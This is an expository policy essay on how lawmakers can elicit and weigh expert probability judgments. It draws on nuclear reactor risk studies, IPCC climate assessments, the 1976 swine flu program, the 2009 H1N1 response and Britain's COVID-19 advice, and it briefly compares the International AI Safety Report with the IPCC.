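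The estimate of the total chance of a melt looks worse. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one melt in 300 reactor-years was only 1.5%. At 1 in 2,000, it was 14%, or about nine times as high. The accident is therefore decent evidence against the lower rate, but one accident can't establish the true rate, and the two plants Rasmussen's team had analyzed differed in design from the one that melted.

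### Expert panels in NUREG-1150

The NRC's next large risk study, NUREG-1150, appeared as a draft in 1987 and in final form in 1990. *Expert opinion in risk analysis* explains that many of its questions concerned events too rare or too severe for experiments to settle, so the best available information was the knowledge of people who had studied them. After critics objected to how the draft had used experts, the project adopted a ten-step procedure.

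The organizers picked experts with differing views and gave them written statements of each issue. They also trained the experts to state probabilities and to recognize common errors, such as giving ranges that are too narrow. The experts then had time to study the issue, break it into parts as they saw fit, and present their analyses to one another. Afterward, specialists interviewed each expert separately and recorded the reasons for each answer. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights. The experts checked the written account of what they had said.

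Even careful organizers can leave a question unclear. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes a panel in the NUREG-1150 project that judged the pressure at which a reactor's containment building would burst. An expert who gave one pressure a 30% probability might have meant that the building would burst at that pressure in 30% of such accidents, or that it had a single bursting pressure and he was 30% sure this was it. The experts debated which meaning was right, and each understood the question somewhat differently.

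*Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* calls the formal process one of the study's major contributions. Some of the paper's authors worked at a laboratory that helped to run the study, so they were hardly neutral. But the written reasons fixed one of the faults that Lewis had found, because critics could now see who had judged what, and why.

### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

In 1989, two groups published estimates of how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced one, covering 69 sites, with funding from the NRC. The power industry funded the other through EPRI. Both used formal elicitation, but Livermore's average estimate of the hazard was much higher at most sites.

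The two studies' medians were much closer than their averages, which suggests that a few extreme answers explained a good deal of the gap. A lawmaker might otherwise have suspected that the industry had paid for a low estimate. Livermore had asked five experts how strongly the ground would shake, and one of them expected far stronger shaking than the others. Analysts came to use two versions of the Livermore results, one with all five experts and one without that expert.

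One expert's answer can matter a lot. In a hypothetical panel, four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000, and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000.

| Weight given to the fifth expert | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|
| One fifth, the same as the others | 1 in 4,800 |
| One hundredth | 1 in 50,000 |
| None | 1 in 100,000 |

The median is 1 in 100,000 whether or not the fifth expert takes part.

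The fifth expert accounted for only part of the gap between Livermore's and EPRI's estimates. Livermore had questioned its ground-motion experts one by one, while EPRI's analysts had chosen and weighted existing models. Budnitz and his colleagues report that several investigations never fully explained the gap. When Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, its estimates fell and the gap narrowed.

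### Four levels of effort

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's panel. The committee chose not to rule on which study was right. It concluded that such disagreements came mostly from procedure, and wrote one that two separate teams could follow and get similar results.

| Level | Who weighs the evidence | How they use other experts |
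|---|---|---|
| 1 | One analyst or a small team | They read the published work |
| 2 | One analyst or a small team | They also contact experts with questions |
| 3 | A team | They bring experts together to debate in workshops |
| 4 | Several evaluators, working separately | A facilitator runs the debates and combines the evaluators' judgments |

Outside reviewers watch the work at every level. Under NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), they attend the workshops in larger studies, challenge the draft models, and finish with a letter stating whether the team followed the procedure and justified its judgments. WASH-1400 received most of its criticism when its team had little reason to change course. Reviewers who take part from the start can object while changes are still easy to make, although they may also grow attached to a project they helped shape.

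The committee wanted the result to represent the range of views in the whole informed technical community. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, call this aim a "census". They quote the committee's suggestion that an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100. They prefer to weight experts by how well they do on tests, as Cooke's classical method has done in several nuclear studies. Their objection has force, because an expert with an unpopular view may be the one who is right. If most specialists work for the industry, a census of their views will also include whatever bias their jobs have given them.

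The NRC now describes the goal as covering all "technically defensible interpretations", so a team can leave out a popular view it can't defend. But the agency concedes that no numerical test can prove a team has succeeded. If two teams get the same answer, they have shown that the procedure is consistent, but both could still be wrong.

### From proponent to evaluator

The committee thought that confusion about the experts' roles had caused much of the trouble in earlier studies, so it defined each role separately. A resource expert, such as a geologist who has mapped the faults near a plant, supplies knowledge of particular data. A proponent argues for a particular theory. An evaluator considers all the theories and decides how much weight each deserves.

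One person can hold more than one of these roles, but not at the same time. Suppose a geologist has published a paper arguing that a fault near a reactor is inactive. She can defend that theory in a workshop as a proponent, while rivals attack it. If she then serves as an evaluator, she has to judge her own theory alongside theirs. She might give a 70% probability that the fault is inactive and 30% that it isn't, with written reasons for both. The NRC requires evaluators to be willing to criticize even models they developed themselves, and the team's leader is supposed to remove any evaluator who keeps favoring a side.

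The NRC doesn't automatically exclude people with conflicts of interest, but it advises recording the conflicts and keeping any single organization from dominating the team. The company that pays for a study may attend workshops only as an observer. The agency also warns against showing evaluators the hazard figures partway through, because the evaluators may steer the result toward a hazard level that the plant's existing design can withstand. Analysts can instead show how much each assumption changes the result, without revealing the result.

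A legislature could separate these roles in the same way. At a hearing, a company's engineer and a campaigner would argue their cases openly as proponents. Legislative staff or outside scientists with no stake would then act as evaluators and publish the weight they gave each argument. This seems safer than asking the engineer to switch from proponent to evaluator, since she may have far more to lose than a geologist whose theory turns out to be wrong.

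If the committee needs the witness as an evaluator, it can borrow another of SSHAC's ideas and ask her for both her own probability and the range she would expect from informed colleagues, including those who disagree with her. Staff can check that range by surveying the colleagues. If she said that no serious expert puts the risk above 1%, but a third of the colleagues surveyed did, she would look much less reliable.

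There is little direct evidence that changing roles makes people less biased. The NRC's advice is based mainly on experience with past projects and interviews with people who worked on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project also gives reason for doubt, because understanding the other side's arguments barely changed either group's estimates.

### Fukushima, cost and time

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The same tsunami disabled all three, so their risks were not independent. If they had been treated as independent, with each having a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in a year, the estimated chance of all three melting down in the same year would have been 1 in 8 trillion. Lewis and his colleagues had warned about such common causes in 1978, and had doubted Rasmussen's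 conclusion that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

The accident led to wider use of SSHAC's procedure, though it didn't test the procedure, because the plant's owners had not used it. In 2012 the NRC told the owners of every operating US nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and the new analyses relied on Level 3 studies. The studies for the Diablo Canyon plant in California and Palo Verde in Arizona were finished in 2015. Nobody will soon know how accurate they are, because the shaking that matters most may come once in 10,000 years or less often.

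Three years is longer than the two-year term of a Congress. In 1997, Budnitz and his colleagues put the cost of the most important studies at a million dollars or more. That is small beside the cost of a reactor, but few committees could pay it for every bill. The largest jump in cost and time comes between Levels 2 and 3, when a project adds formal workshops and its manager needs to spend at least half of their working time on it.

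Lawmakers would seldom need a full panel. SSHAC's members thought that most technical questions didn't require one, and the NRC recommends a Level 1 study to check whether an older, larger study needs replacing. The NRC's newer *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) covers elicitation on any technical issue with sparse data. For a bill due within months, legislative staff could run something like a Level 2 study. They would read the research, question the main proponents on each side, write down the weight they give each argument, and have two or three outside reviewers challenge the draft before legislators see it.

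## Climate change: assessment panels and contested hearings

Climate scientists have long records of what they study, an advantage over the engineers who estimated the chance of a first reactor meltdown. On June 23, 1988, James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, used about a century of temperature readings to give a US Senate committee a figure of 99%, which people have often attached to the wrong claim.

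### What the 99% referred to

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, told senators that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that the greenhouse effect was the cause, and that it was starting to make heat waves more likely. His 99% confidence applied only to the claim that the warming was a real trend. The world had warmed by almost 0.4°C compared with its 1950–1980 average, and he put the probability of so large a warming by chance at about 1%. He claimed "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was the cause, but gave no number. He also said nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

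The next day's front-page story in the New York Times, reprinted in *Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate* (Bradley, 2023), reported that Hansen was 99% certain that carbon dioxide and other gases had caused the warming trend. The report that the Associated Press (2018) republished thirty years later put the chance that he was wrong about the cause at only 1%. Neither story said that he blamed that summer's drought on the gases, but most others did, according to *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs (Hansen, 2021). Twenty years after the hearing, Craig (2008), in Columbia University's magazine, still applied the 99% to the claim that pollution was causing droughts and heat waves.

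Hansen calls the Times story accurate, so he may have been almost as sure of the cause as of the trend. But the cause needed separate evidence, because a brighter sun could also have produced a real trend. To argue that it hadn't, Hansen needed measurements of the sun's output.

Even for the trend, the 1% is easy to misread. It is the chance of seeing so much warming without a trend, not the chance that the warming was a fluke. If a real trend would produce that much warming 80% of the time, the observed warming is 80 times as likely with a trend as without one. A senator who initially thought a trend was 50% likely should then have moved to about 99%, but one who began at 10% should have moved only to about 90%.

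Stephen Schneider, another climate scientist, described the aftermath of Hansen's testimony to a House subcommittee in 1989. According to his *Global Warming*, many researchers who hadn't read Hansen's exact words believed he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect, and they reacted angrily. A colleague asked Hansen for a written clarification to read out at a National Academy of Sciences meeting. He refused, partly because news of even a minor flaw might cast doubt on his testimony. His stake in the cause gave him a reason not to correct a misunderstanding. If the committee had sent him written questions about the trend, its cause and the drought, it could have published his answers without asking him to admit a mistake.

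The senators also couldn't tell how many scientists agreed with Hansen. That same morning, a senior NASA scientist had told a meeting of about 30 colleagues that "no respectable scientist" would say anyone had already detected human-made warming. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018) concludes that Hansen was right about detection, but lawmakers in 1988 needed a way to learn whether he spoke for most of his field or was ahead of it.

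### How the climate panel rates a statement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988, regularly reports to governments on what climate scientists think. *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, describes the procedure. Governments agree on the outline and nominate authors, and more than a thousand scientists work unpaid on the drafts and reviews. Outside experts comment on each chapter's first draft, and both they and governments comment on the second. The 2007 assessment drew 90,000 comments. Review editors check that the authors consider the comments, but the lead authors make the final decisions.

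The authors also rate their main findings on the scales described in the section on words and numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn in their guidance that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident. They suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion, much as in Delphi or IDEA. Authors should also give a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind each rating. Under IPCC (2024) procedures, the review editors must make sure that an annex describes any important scientific disagreements that remain.

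Finally, scientists and government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus, as Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* explains. Some of these governments have a large stake in the wording. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the summary of the panel's latest synthesis report. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias the text.

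Because the summary requires consensus, the presence of a warning is stronger evidence than the absence of one. When Saudi Arabia accepts a warning, it is in effect testifying against its own interest. A missing warning may mean that the evidence was weak, or that one delegation objected. Legislative staff can check for the missing warning in the underlying chapters, which governments accept without line-by-line discussion. The IPCC allows later changes to those chapters to match the summary, but it lists the changes in writing (IPCC 2024).

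A standing panel can also return to the same question, so lawmakers can follow how the field's judgment changes without having to decide which witness to believe. In 1995 the IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. It called human activity the "likely" main cause of recent warming in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

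### Ratings without clear claims

The InterAcademy Council reviewed the panel's process after critics found errors in the 2007 assessment, including one about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. The council considered the process successful overall but found serious faults in the ratings of uncertainty. The panel's three working groups had each used a different scale. In the group on the impacts of climate change, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and authors had given this rating to claims with little evidence.

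One such claim was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall "by up to 50% by 2020". It rested on a few unpublished studies, and the words "up to" made it almost impossible to refute. Authors also expressed "very high confidence" that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. Even a clairvoyant could not judge that claim without knowing which impacts it meant, how much harm and by when. The reviewers wanted authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. They also complained that nobody could tell whose judgments the ratings represented or how the authors had agreed on them.

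At the time, the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors, although people had questioned its chairman's work for energy companies. The reviewers didn't investigate that complaint, but they recommended a policy, which the panel adopted in May 2011. It added a disclosure form and procedures that November (IPCC 2016).

The IPCC's current conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2024) requires authors to disclose relevant jobs, investments, patents and research funding, as well as significant unpaid roles such as a seat on a campaign group's board. An author with a conflict that can't be resolved may stay only if their contribution is unique and the panel can manage the conflict, and the panel must then publish its reasons. Authors should also avoid approving their own text on behalf of a government.

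Like the National Academies, the panel treats a strong view as a bias to be balanced with other views rather than a conflict of interest. Its conflict-of-interest policy therefore doesn't cover much of what makes an expert interested, such as a reputation built on one prediction. The disclosure forms are also confidential, so a legislator who relies on a rated statement usually can't see what its authors own.

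### What separate interviews revealed

The InterAcademy Council warned that experts who try to reach consensus informally often underestimate the probability of extreme outcomes, and it recommended formal elicitation for key results where practical. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors only to consider formal elicitation.

For *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists separately and asked for probability distributions. They found more disagreement than consensus documents usually conveyed, except on how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. On that question, one expert expected well under 1°C and was nearly certain of it, while most of the others centered their answers on 2 to 3°C. The IPCC's range at the time, 1.5 to 4.5°C, didn't show whether most experts agreed and one confidently dissented, or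 whether they were split into two hostile camps.

Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues (2007) found a deeper split when they interviewed 12 scientists about the Atlantic currents that help keep northern Europe warm. Assuming 4°C of warming by 2100, three of them put the chance of triggering a collapse of the currents above 40%, while four put it at or near zero. That year the IPCC called a large, abrupt change in the currents during the century "very unlikely", meaning less than 10%. The two questions differ, since the panel didn't assume 4°C of warming and a collapse triggered by 2100 might come later. But a government planning for the worst would want to know that a quarter of the specialists interviewed thought the risk was so high.

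Interviews can't replace an assessment, because 12 or 16 people can't review a whole literature, and the choice of people affects the spread of estimates. A panel could easily combine the two by publishing its authors' private estimates, without names, beside the agreed rating.

### Elicitation on melting ice sheets

Sea-level rise is a good test for elicitation because computer models long handled the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica poorly. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall (2013) used Cooke's classical method with a panel of more than a dozen ice-sheet specialists. The panel's weighted estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 had a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm.

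The two repeated the exercise in 2019 with three colleagues, including Cooke and Michael Oppenheimer, who had testified beside Hansen in 1988. In separate American and European workshops, 22 experts answered 16 seed questions from their field and gave estimates for two levels of warming.

| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

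With the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers added, the 95th percentile for 5°C came to more than 2 meters.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave 0.63 to 1.01 meters as the "likely" range of sea level rise for very high emissions. It also warned, with "low confidence", that a rise approaching 2 meters could not be ruled out, and supported this warning with the 2019 elicitation and a model of collapsing ice cliffs. This seems a reasonable way to use an elicitation that nobody can check for decades. The danger is that a city engineer will treat 1.01 meters as the maximum. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so the chance of a rise above the range could be as high as 17% if the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends.

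Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal (2015) objected that the first study's single distribution hid strong disagreement among its experts. They reanalyzed the same answers with a method that gave outliers less influence, and the high-end estimate fell from 84 cm to 53 cm. They also showed that the original figure depended on assumptions the experts had never stated about the shape of the distributions. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke defended their approach in a reply. The criticism is strongest for planners who care about the tail, because the choice of method changed the high-end estimate by 31 cm.

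The larger panel in 2019 may have helped. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reanalyzes 49 studies, finds that the combined answers become more stable as the number of experts grows. The ice-sheet studies also used seed questions to test the people who made the judgments, which the IPCC's ratings don't do. A supporter of the method writes in *Resources* that this testing helped overcome scientists' "healthy suspicion" of expert judgment. Still, seed questions about ice sheets today can't show who understands how ice sheets would behave in a world 5°C warmer.

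### Hearings with one scientist per side

While the IPCC was refining its ratings, US committees kept inviting scientists who disagreed with one another. For a House science committee hearing on climate science in March 2017, the Republican majority invited Judith Curry, John Christy and Roger Pielke Jr., and the Democrats invited Michael Mann. Curry and Christy doubted mainstream estimates of human influence on the climate. Pielke accepted that people were warming the planet but disputed claims that this had raised the cost of disasters. Counting the panel as three against one would have obscured this difference among the majority's witnesses.

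The panel also poorly represented opinion in the field. William Anderegg and colleagues (2010) found that 97 to 98% of the most actively publishing climate researchers accepted the IPCC's main conclusions about human-caused warming. If staff drew four witnesses at random from a field with 97% agreement, all four would agree about 89% of the time, and they would split evenly only about once in 200 draws. When each party picks two witnesses, the panel can split evenly whenever one party finds two willing dissenters.

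Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2003) found that after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, prominent skeptics testified about as often as leading mainstream scientists. But Xinsheng Liu and colleagues (2015) studied testimony over a longer period, from 1969 to 2007, and found that most scientists who took a position accepted that humans were causing warming, though few members read decades of testimony before a vote.

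Telling members the true balance of expert opinion may not be enough for them to perceive it accurately. In experiments by Derek Koehler (2016), all participants saw how many experts held each view on a question, but those who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement. A chair who wants to hear a dissenter could reduce this effect by inviting witnesses in rough proportion to opinion in the field, or by having staff present a survey of the field before anyone testifies.

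Members of Congress have usually asked about witnesses' funding late and selectively. In 2015 the New York Times reported that Willie Soon, an astrophysicist and climate skeptic who had testified to the Senate, had received more than $1.2 million from fossil-fuel interests. Soon denied that money had motivated his research. Representative Raúl Grijalva then asked seven universities about the funding and correspondence of seven academics, mostly skeptics, who had testified on climate. Several of them had no known industry funding. The American Meteorological Society warned that singling out researchers for their views could discourage others, and Grijalva conceded that asking for the correspondence was an overreach. If members asked every witness the same disclosure questions, they would look less like they were punishing opponents.

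### What AI assessments can borrow

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate advisers, but the writers control the text, so no government can block a sentence. The report comes out about once a year, with shorter updates in between, whereas an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. Both differences from the IPCC seem wise given how fast AI changes, though a government can more easily disown a report it never approved.

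The International AI Safety Report does not use the IPCC's ratings. Its 2026 edition describes the evidence for each risk in ordinary prose, without a common scale that ties words to probabilities. It also describes disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Lawmakers can't tell whether those experts' estimates range from 1% to 5% or from 1% to 50%, or whether the report's writers became more worried after the 2025 edition.

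Copying the climate panel's scale wouldn't fix this by itself, because AI researchers have less to base their ratings on. Schneider told the House that scientists could test climate models against the seasons, ancient climates and other planets. Physicists had understood since the nineteenth century how carbon dioxide traps heat. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a more capable system will behave, and no past AI catastrophes to compare with their forecasts.

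The InterAcademy Council thought likelihood ratings unsuitable for climate findings that depend on models of human choices, and recommended showing how the results change with the assumptions. Human choices also affect AI risk. By the Council's standard, the report's writers could rate a claim such as "by the end of next year, an AI system will complete this cyberattack in a government test". For extinction or a permanent loss of control, they would do better to collect private estimates from a published list of experts and print them all, with each expert's reasons and interests, than to agree on a single likelihood term.

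## Pandemics: expert advice under time pressure

Climate assessments take years, but in March 1976, US officials had two weeks to decide whether to prepare to vaccinate the whole country against a flu virus that might never spread. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for a new health secretary, reconstructs that decision from official files and interviews with the people who made it.

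### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976, a flu virus normally found in pigs made 13 recruits ill at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One of them died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 people there had caught the virus. Experts thought a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. But doctors who looked for the virus elsewhere found no sign that it was spreading between people.

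On March 10, the government's vaccine advisers met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, although the flu specialist Edwin Kilbourne thought one was very likely. None of them told the others a number. They agreed that a pandemic was possible, that companies should make a vaccine, and that officials should plan how to give it. The possibility was soon described in much more definite terms.

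| Date in 1976 | Speaker or writer | How likely a pandemic sounded |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most advisers, privately | 2 to 20% |
| March 13 | David Sencer, head of the CDC, in a memo | "a strong possibility" |
| March 15 | David Mathews, health secretary, to the budget director | "there will be a major flu epidemic" |
| March 24 | President Ford, to the press | "a very real possibility" |
| April | Theodore Cooper, the top health official under Mathews, to Congress | "a good likelihood" |

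Mathews also wrote that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. He had treated two questions as one, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. An adviser who gave each a 2% chance would have put the chance of a pandemic like 1918's at 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500.

The advisers' probability estimates varied enough to affect the decision. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. At a 20% chance, the expected cost was $1.2 billion, far more than the $135 million that Ford requested. At 2% it was $120 million, so even a perfect vaccine would not quite have paid for itself. Their study used the Delphi method to estimate the odds, drawing on anonymous estimates from experts who included some of the government's advisers. It was published on September 30, one day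 before vaccinations began.

Ford tried to find dissent. He invited a group of scientists to the White House, asked for a show of hands, and then asked for objections. Nobody spoke, and nobody accepted his offer to discuss doubts privately in the Oval Office. One scientist later regretted keeping quiet. Several guests thought Ford had already decided and was using them as props. The organizers had also left out Russell Alexander, the adviser who had argued most clearly for making the vaccine but waiting to use it.

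Disclosure forms would not have shown most of the experts' interests. One of the scientists at the White House ran the virus laboratories of Merck, a vaccine manufacturer, but Neustadt and Fineberg put more weight on the experts' causes and careers. Kilbourne was promoting his theory that pandemics occur roughly every 11 years. Others saw a chance to show the public what preventive medicine could do.

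### What Congress heard and voted for

Cooper was the main witness at the April hearings, and legislators treated his "good likelihood" as a scientific finding. Congress approved the full $135 million within three weeks of Ford's announcement.

The program then stalled because insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. At House hearings that summer, they said they couldn't calculate how many people would sue, even if most of the suits were baseless. Members suspected them of exploiting the emergency to charge more. The insurers were interested witnesses, but they were also the only ones whose money depended on judging this risk well, so their refusal deserved more attention.

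On July 19, Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was still unknown. By then, no new case had appeared anywhere for months, and most specialists thought the odds were falling. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability described as "unknown" can't be reported as falling.

A number could have. Suppose an adviser had said 10% in March, and thought that so quiet a spring and early summer was 30% likely if a pandemic was coming and 99% likely if it wasn't. Her estimate in July should have been:

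(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 3%

In August, a mysterious and deadly illness broke out among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. For four days, swine flu seemed a possible cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out on August 5, but the scare had already built support for a liability bill. On August 10 the Senate passed the bill, which made the federal government the defendant in any claim over the vaccine. The House then approved it by three to one, although members didn't have copies of the text.

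Vaccinations began on October 1, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine. In late November, doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. Cooper suspended the program on December 16. Early estimates put the risk at about 1 in 105,000, or roughly 380 cases among 40 million people. That harm would have been small compared with the harm from a pandemic, but no pandemic occurred.

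An event with a 2 to 20% chance usually doesn't happen, so the outcome doesn't prove that the advisers' odds were wrong. Sencer made a clearer mistake when he combined making the vaccine and giving it into a single "go or no go" choice. Manufacturers needed an order by late March to secure enough eggs to grow the virus, but injections could not start for months.

### Asking what would change the advice

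Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking experts for probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. They expected resistance, since Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give Mathews and Ford any figures, and many doctors thought it unprofessional to state a number without laboratory results to support it.

For experts who won't give odds, the authors propose a second question, based on one that Alexander raised and nobody answered: what evidence, on which points and by when, would make you change your advice, and to what? An adviser in March 1976 might have answered, "If no outbreak has appeared outside Fort Dix by September, store the vaccine." Cooper would then have had something to check in July. Legislators can ask any witness this question, which is harder to evade than a request for a percentage.

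They also wanted scientists outside the flu field to check the specialists' reasoning, because close-knit panels tend toward groupthink and overselling. This seems sound, but outsiders can check only the reasoning that a panel writes down.

### The anonymous committee of 2009

On June 11, 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, another swine flu. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advised WHO, which kept most of their names secret, saying this would protect them from pressure. Governments spent heavily on vaccines and drugs, and the disease proved milder than many had feared. In 2010, journalists reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that made flu drugs, and that WHO had not published these ties.

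The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, held an inquiry. Its health committee's report, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), called the handling of the pandemic alarming. In June 2010 the full assembly endorsed the committee's conclusions, saying that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger and that public money had gone to waste (PACE, 2010).

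The assembly (PACE) also found "grave shortcomings" in how openly the decisions were made. WHO published the committee members' names two months later, in August.

WHO had meanwhile appointed a review committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 program. In 2011 the committee reported finding no evidence of malfeasance or commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticized WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret and for its weak procedures on conflicts of interest. The secrecy had made the suspicion hard to rebut, because outsiders couldn't check who had advised what.

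Inside Story describes a simpler explanation from two Canadian doctors, who blamed WHO's rigid pandemic plans and a change in its definition of a pandemic, which no longer required widespread severe disease. On this account, WHO announced that a virus had spread, and much of the public took this to mean that it was deadly, the same confusion as in Mathews's note. WHO has since begun to assess severity separately from spread, and it now publishes the names of Emergency Committee members when it convenes them.

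### Britain's "reasonable worst case"

During COVID-19, British officials planned around a "reasonable worst case". Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, defines it as the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. Unlike a forecast, it describes the bad end of the range of outcomes instead of the middle, and it leaves out how governments and frightened people will respond.

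Suppose modelers think that, without new restrictions, a winter wave will most likely kill 20,000 people but has a 5% chance of killing more than 80,000. With restrictions, they expect 8,000 deaths. A hospital planner may need only the 80,000 figure, but a legislator deciding on restrictions needs all three. If the government imposes restrictions and 8,000 people die, that doesn't prove the worst-case forecast wrong, because it was for a winter without new restrictions.

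In autumn 2020, the UK government used draft worst-case scenarios in its public argument for a second lockdown. When the real figures were lower, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modelers as if the scenarios had been predictions. Hallett concludes that ministers did not understand the difference between a prediction and a scenario, which shows what would happen under particular assumptions.

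The word "reasonable" in "reasonable worst case" also implies a probability without giving a number. A committee should ask how likely the outcome is to be worse than that case, and should also ask for an ordinary forecast.

### Consensus and dissent

In 2021, two House of Commons committees called Britain's early response to COVID-19 one of the country's worst public health failures. They blamed groupthink, a slow and gradual approach, and a belief that Britain was a special case. They also found that official scientific advice had lacked transparency, input from other countries, and real challenge from outside experts. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, on planning before the pandemic, similarly found that advisers lacked the freedom to express dissent and that ministers didn't question them enough, according to The Independent.

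Hallett is less critical of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. She finds that it gave high-quality advice under great pressure. But its minutes presented a single consensus view, left out minority opinions, and only occasionally included the group's level of confidence. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on its modeling subgroup, thought this gave ministers too few options. Officials who attended meetings could hear the disagreements, and the chief advisers described them to the prime minister in person, but anyone who had only the minutes could miss them.

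Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended consensus. He argued that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. This is a good argument against sending conflicting memos, but a weaker one against a one-page summary with the group's median, its full range, and the main reason for the disagreement. Hallett wants to keep the consensus but have future minutes state the group's confidence and explain what is causing the uncertainty.

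Advisers can also leave out options they guess politicians won't accept. John Edmunds, another of the modelers, said his group spent too little time on lockdowns in early March 2020 because it wasn't clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. A legislator could guard against this by asking witnesses which options they left out, and why.

Hallett also recommends a standing register of experts, refreshed through open calls, because SAGE's organizers tended to pick people they knew. The UK government broadly agrees with her recommendations. If experts declared their interests when they joined the register, nobody would need to collect declarations in the first week of an emergency.

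### How well experts forecast COVID-19

For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) ran 13 surveys of infectious disease modelers in the United States between February and May 2020. They averaged the answers with equal weights. The combined forecast was more consistently accurate than any one expert's, though it was rarely the best on a given question. Averaging was a sensible choice because nobody could know in advance which expert would be best.

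The experts' combined forecast could still be badly wrong. In mid-March, it was about 20,000 reported US cases by March 29, with an 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500. The actual count was more than 120,000. Increased testing may explain part of the gap, since the number of reported cases depends on testing as well as on the spread of the virus.

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, compared 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, with 2,086 members of the public. In April 2020, each person made four numerical predictions about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, or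 45%, and the experts substantially underestimated how bad the pandemic would be.

The public did worse, including the quarter who scored highest on a test of numeracy. Expertise therefore helped, but lawmakers should have treated the experts' ranges as too narrow. All 140 experts were judging the same pandemic, so their results are closer to one hard test than to 140 separate ones. The results can't show that experts will underestimate the next outbreak, and the advisers of 1976 overestimated theirs.

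A committee should ask for both human judgments and computer model forecasts. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarizes three studies that compared the two, one on flu and two on COVID-19. People tended to beat the models at predicting cases, but in the COVID-19 studies the combined models were better at predicting deaths. This may be because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can easily use.

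### Quick rounds and reversible decisions

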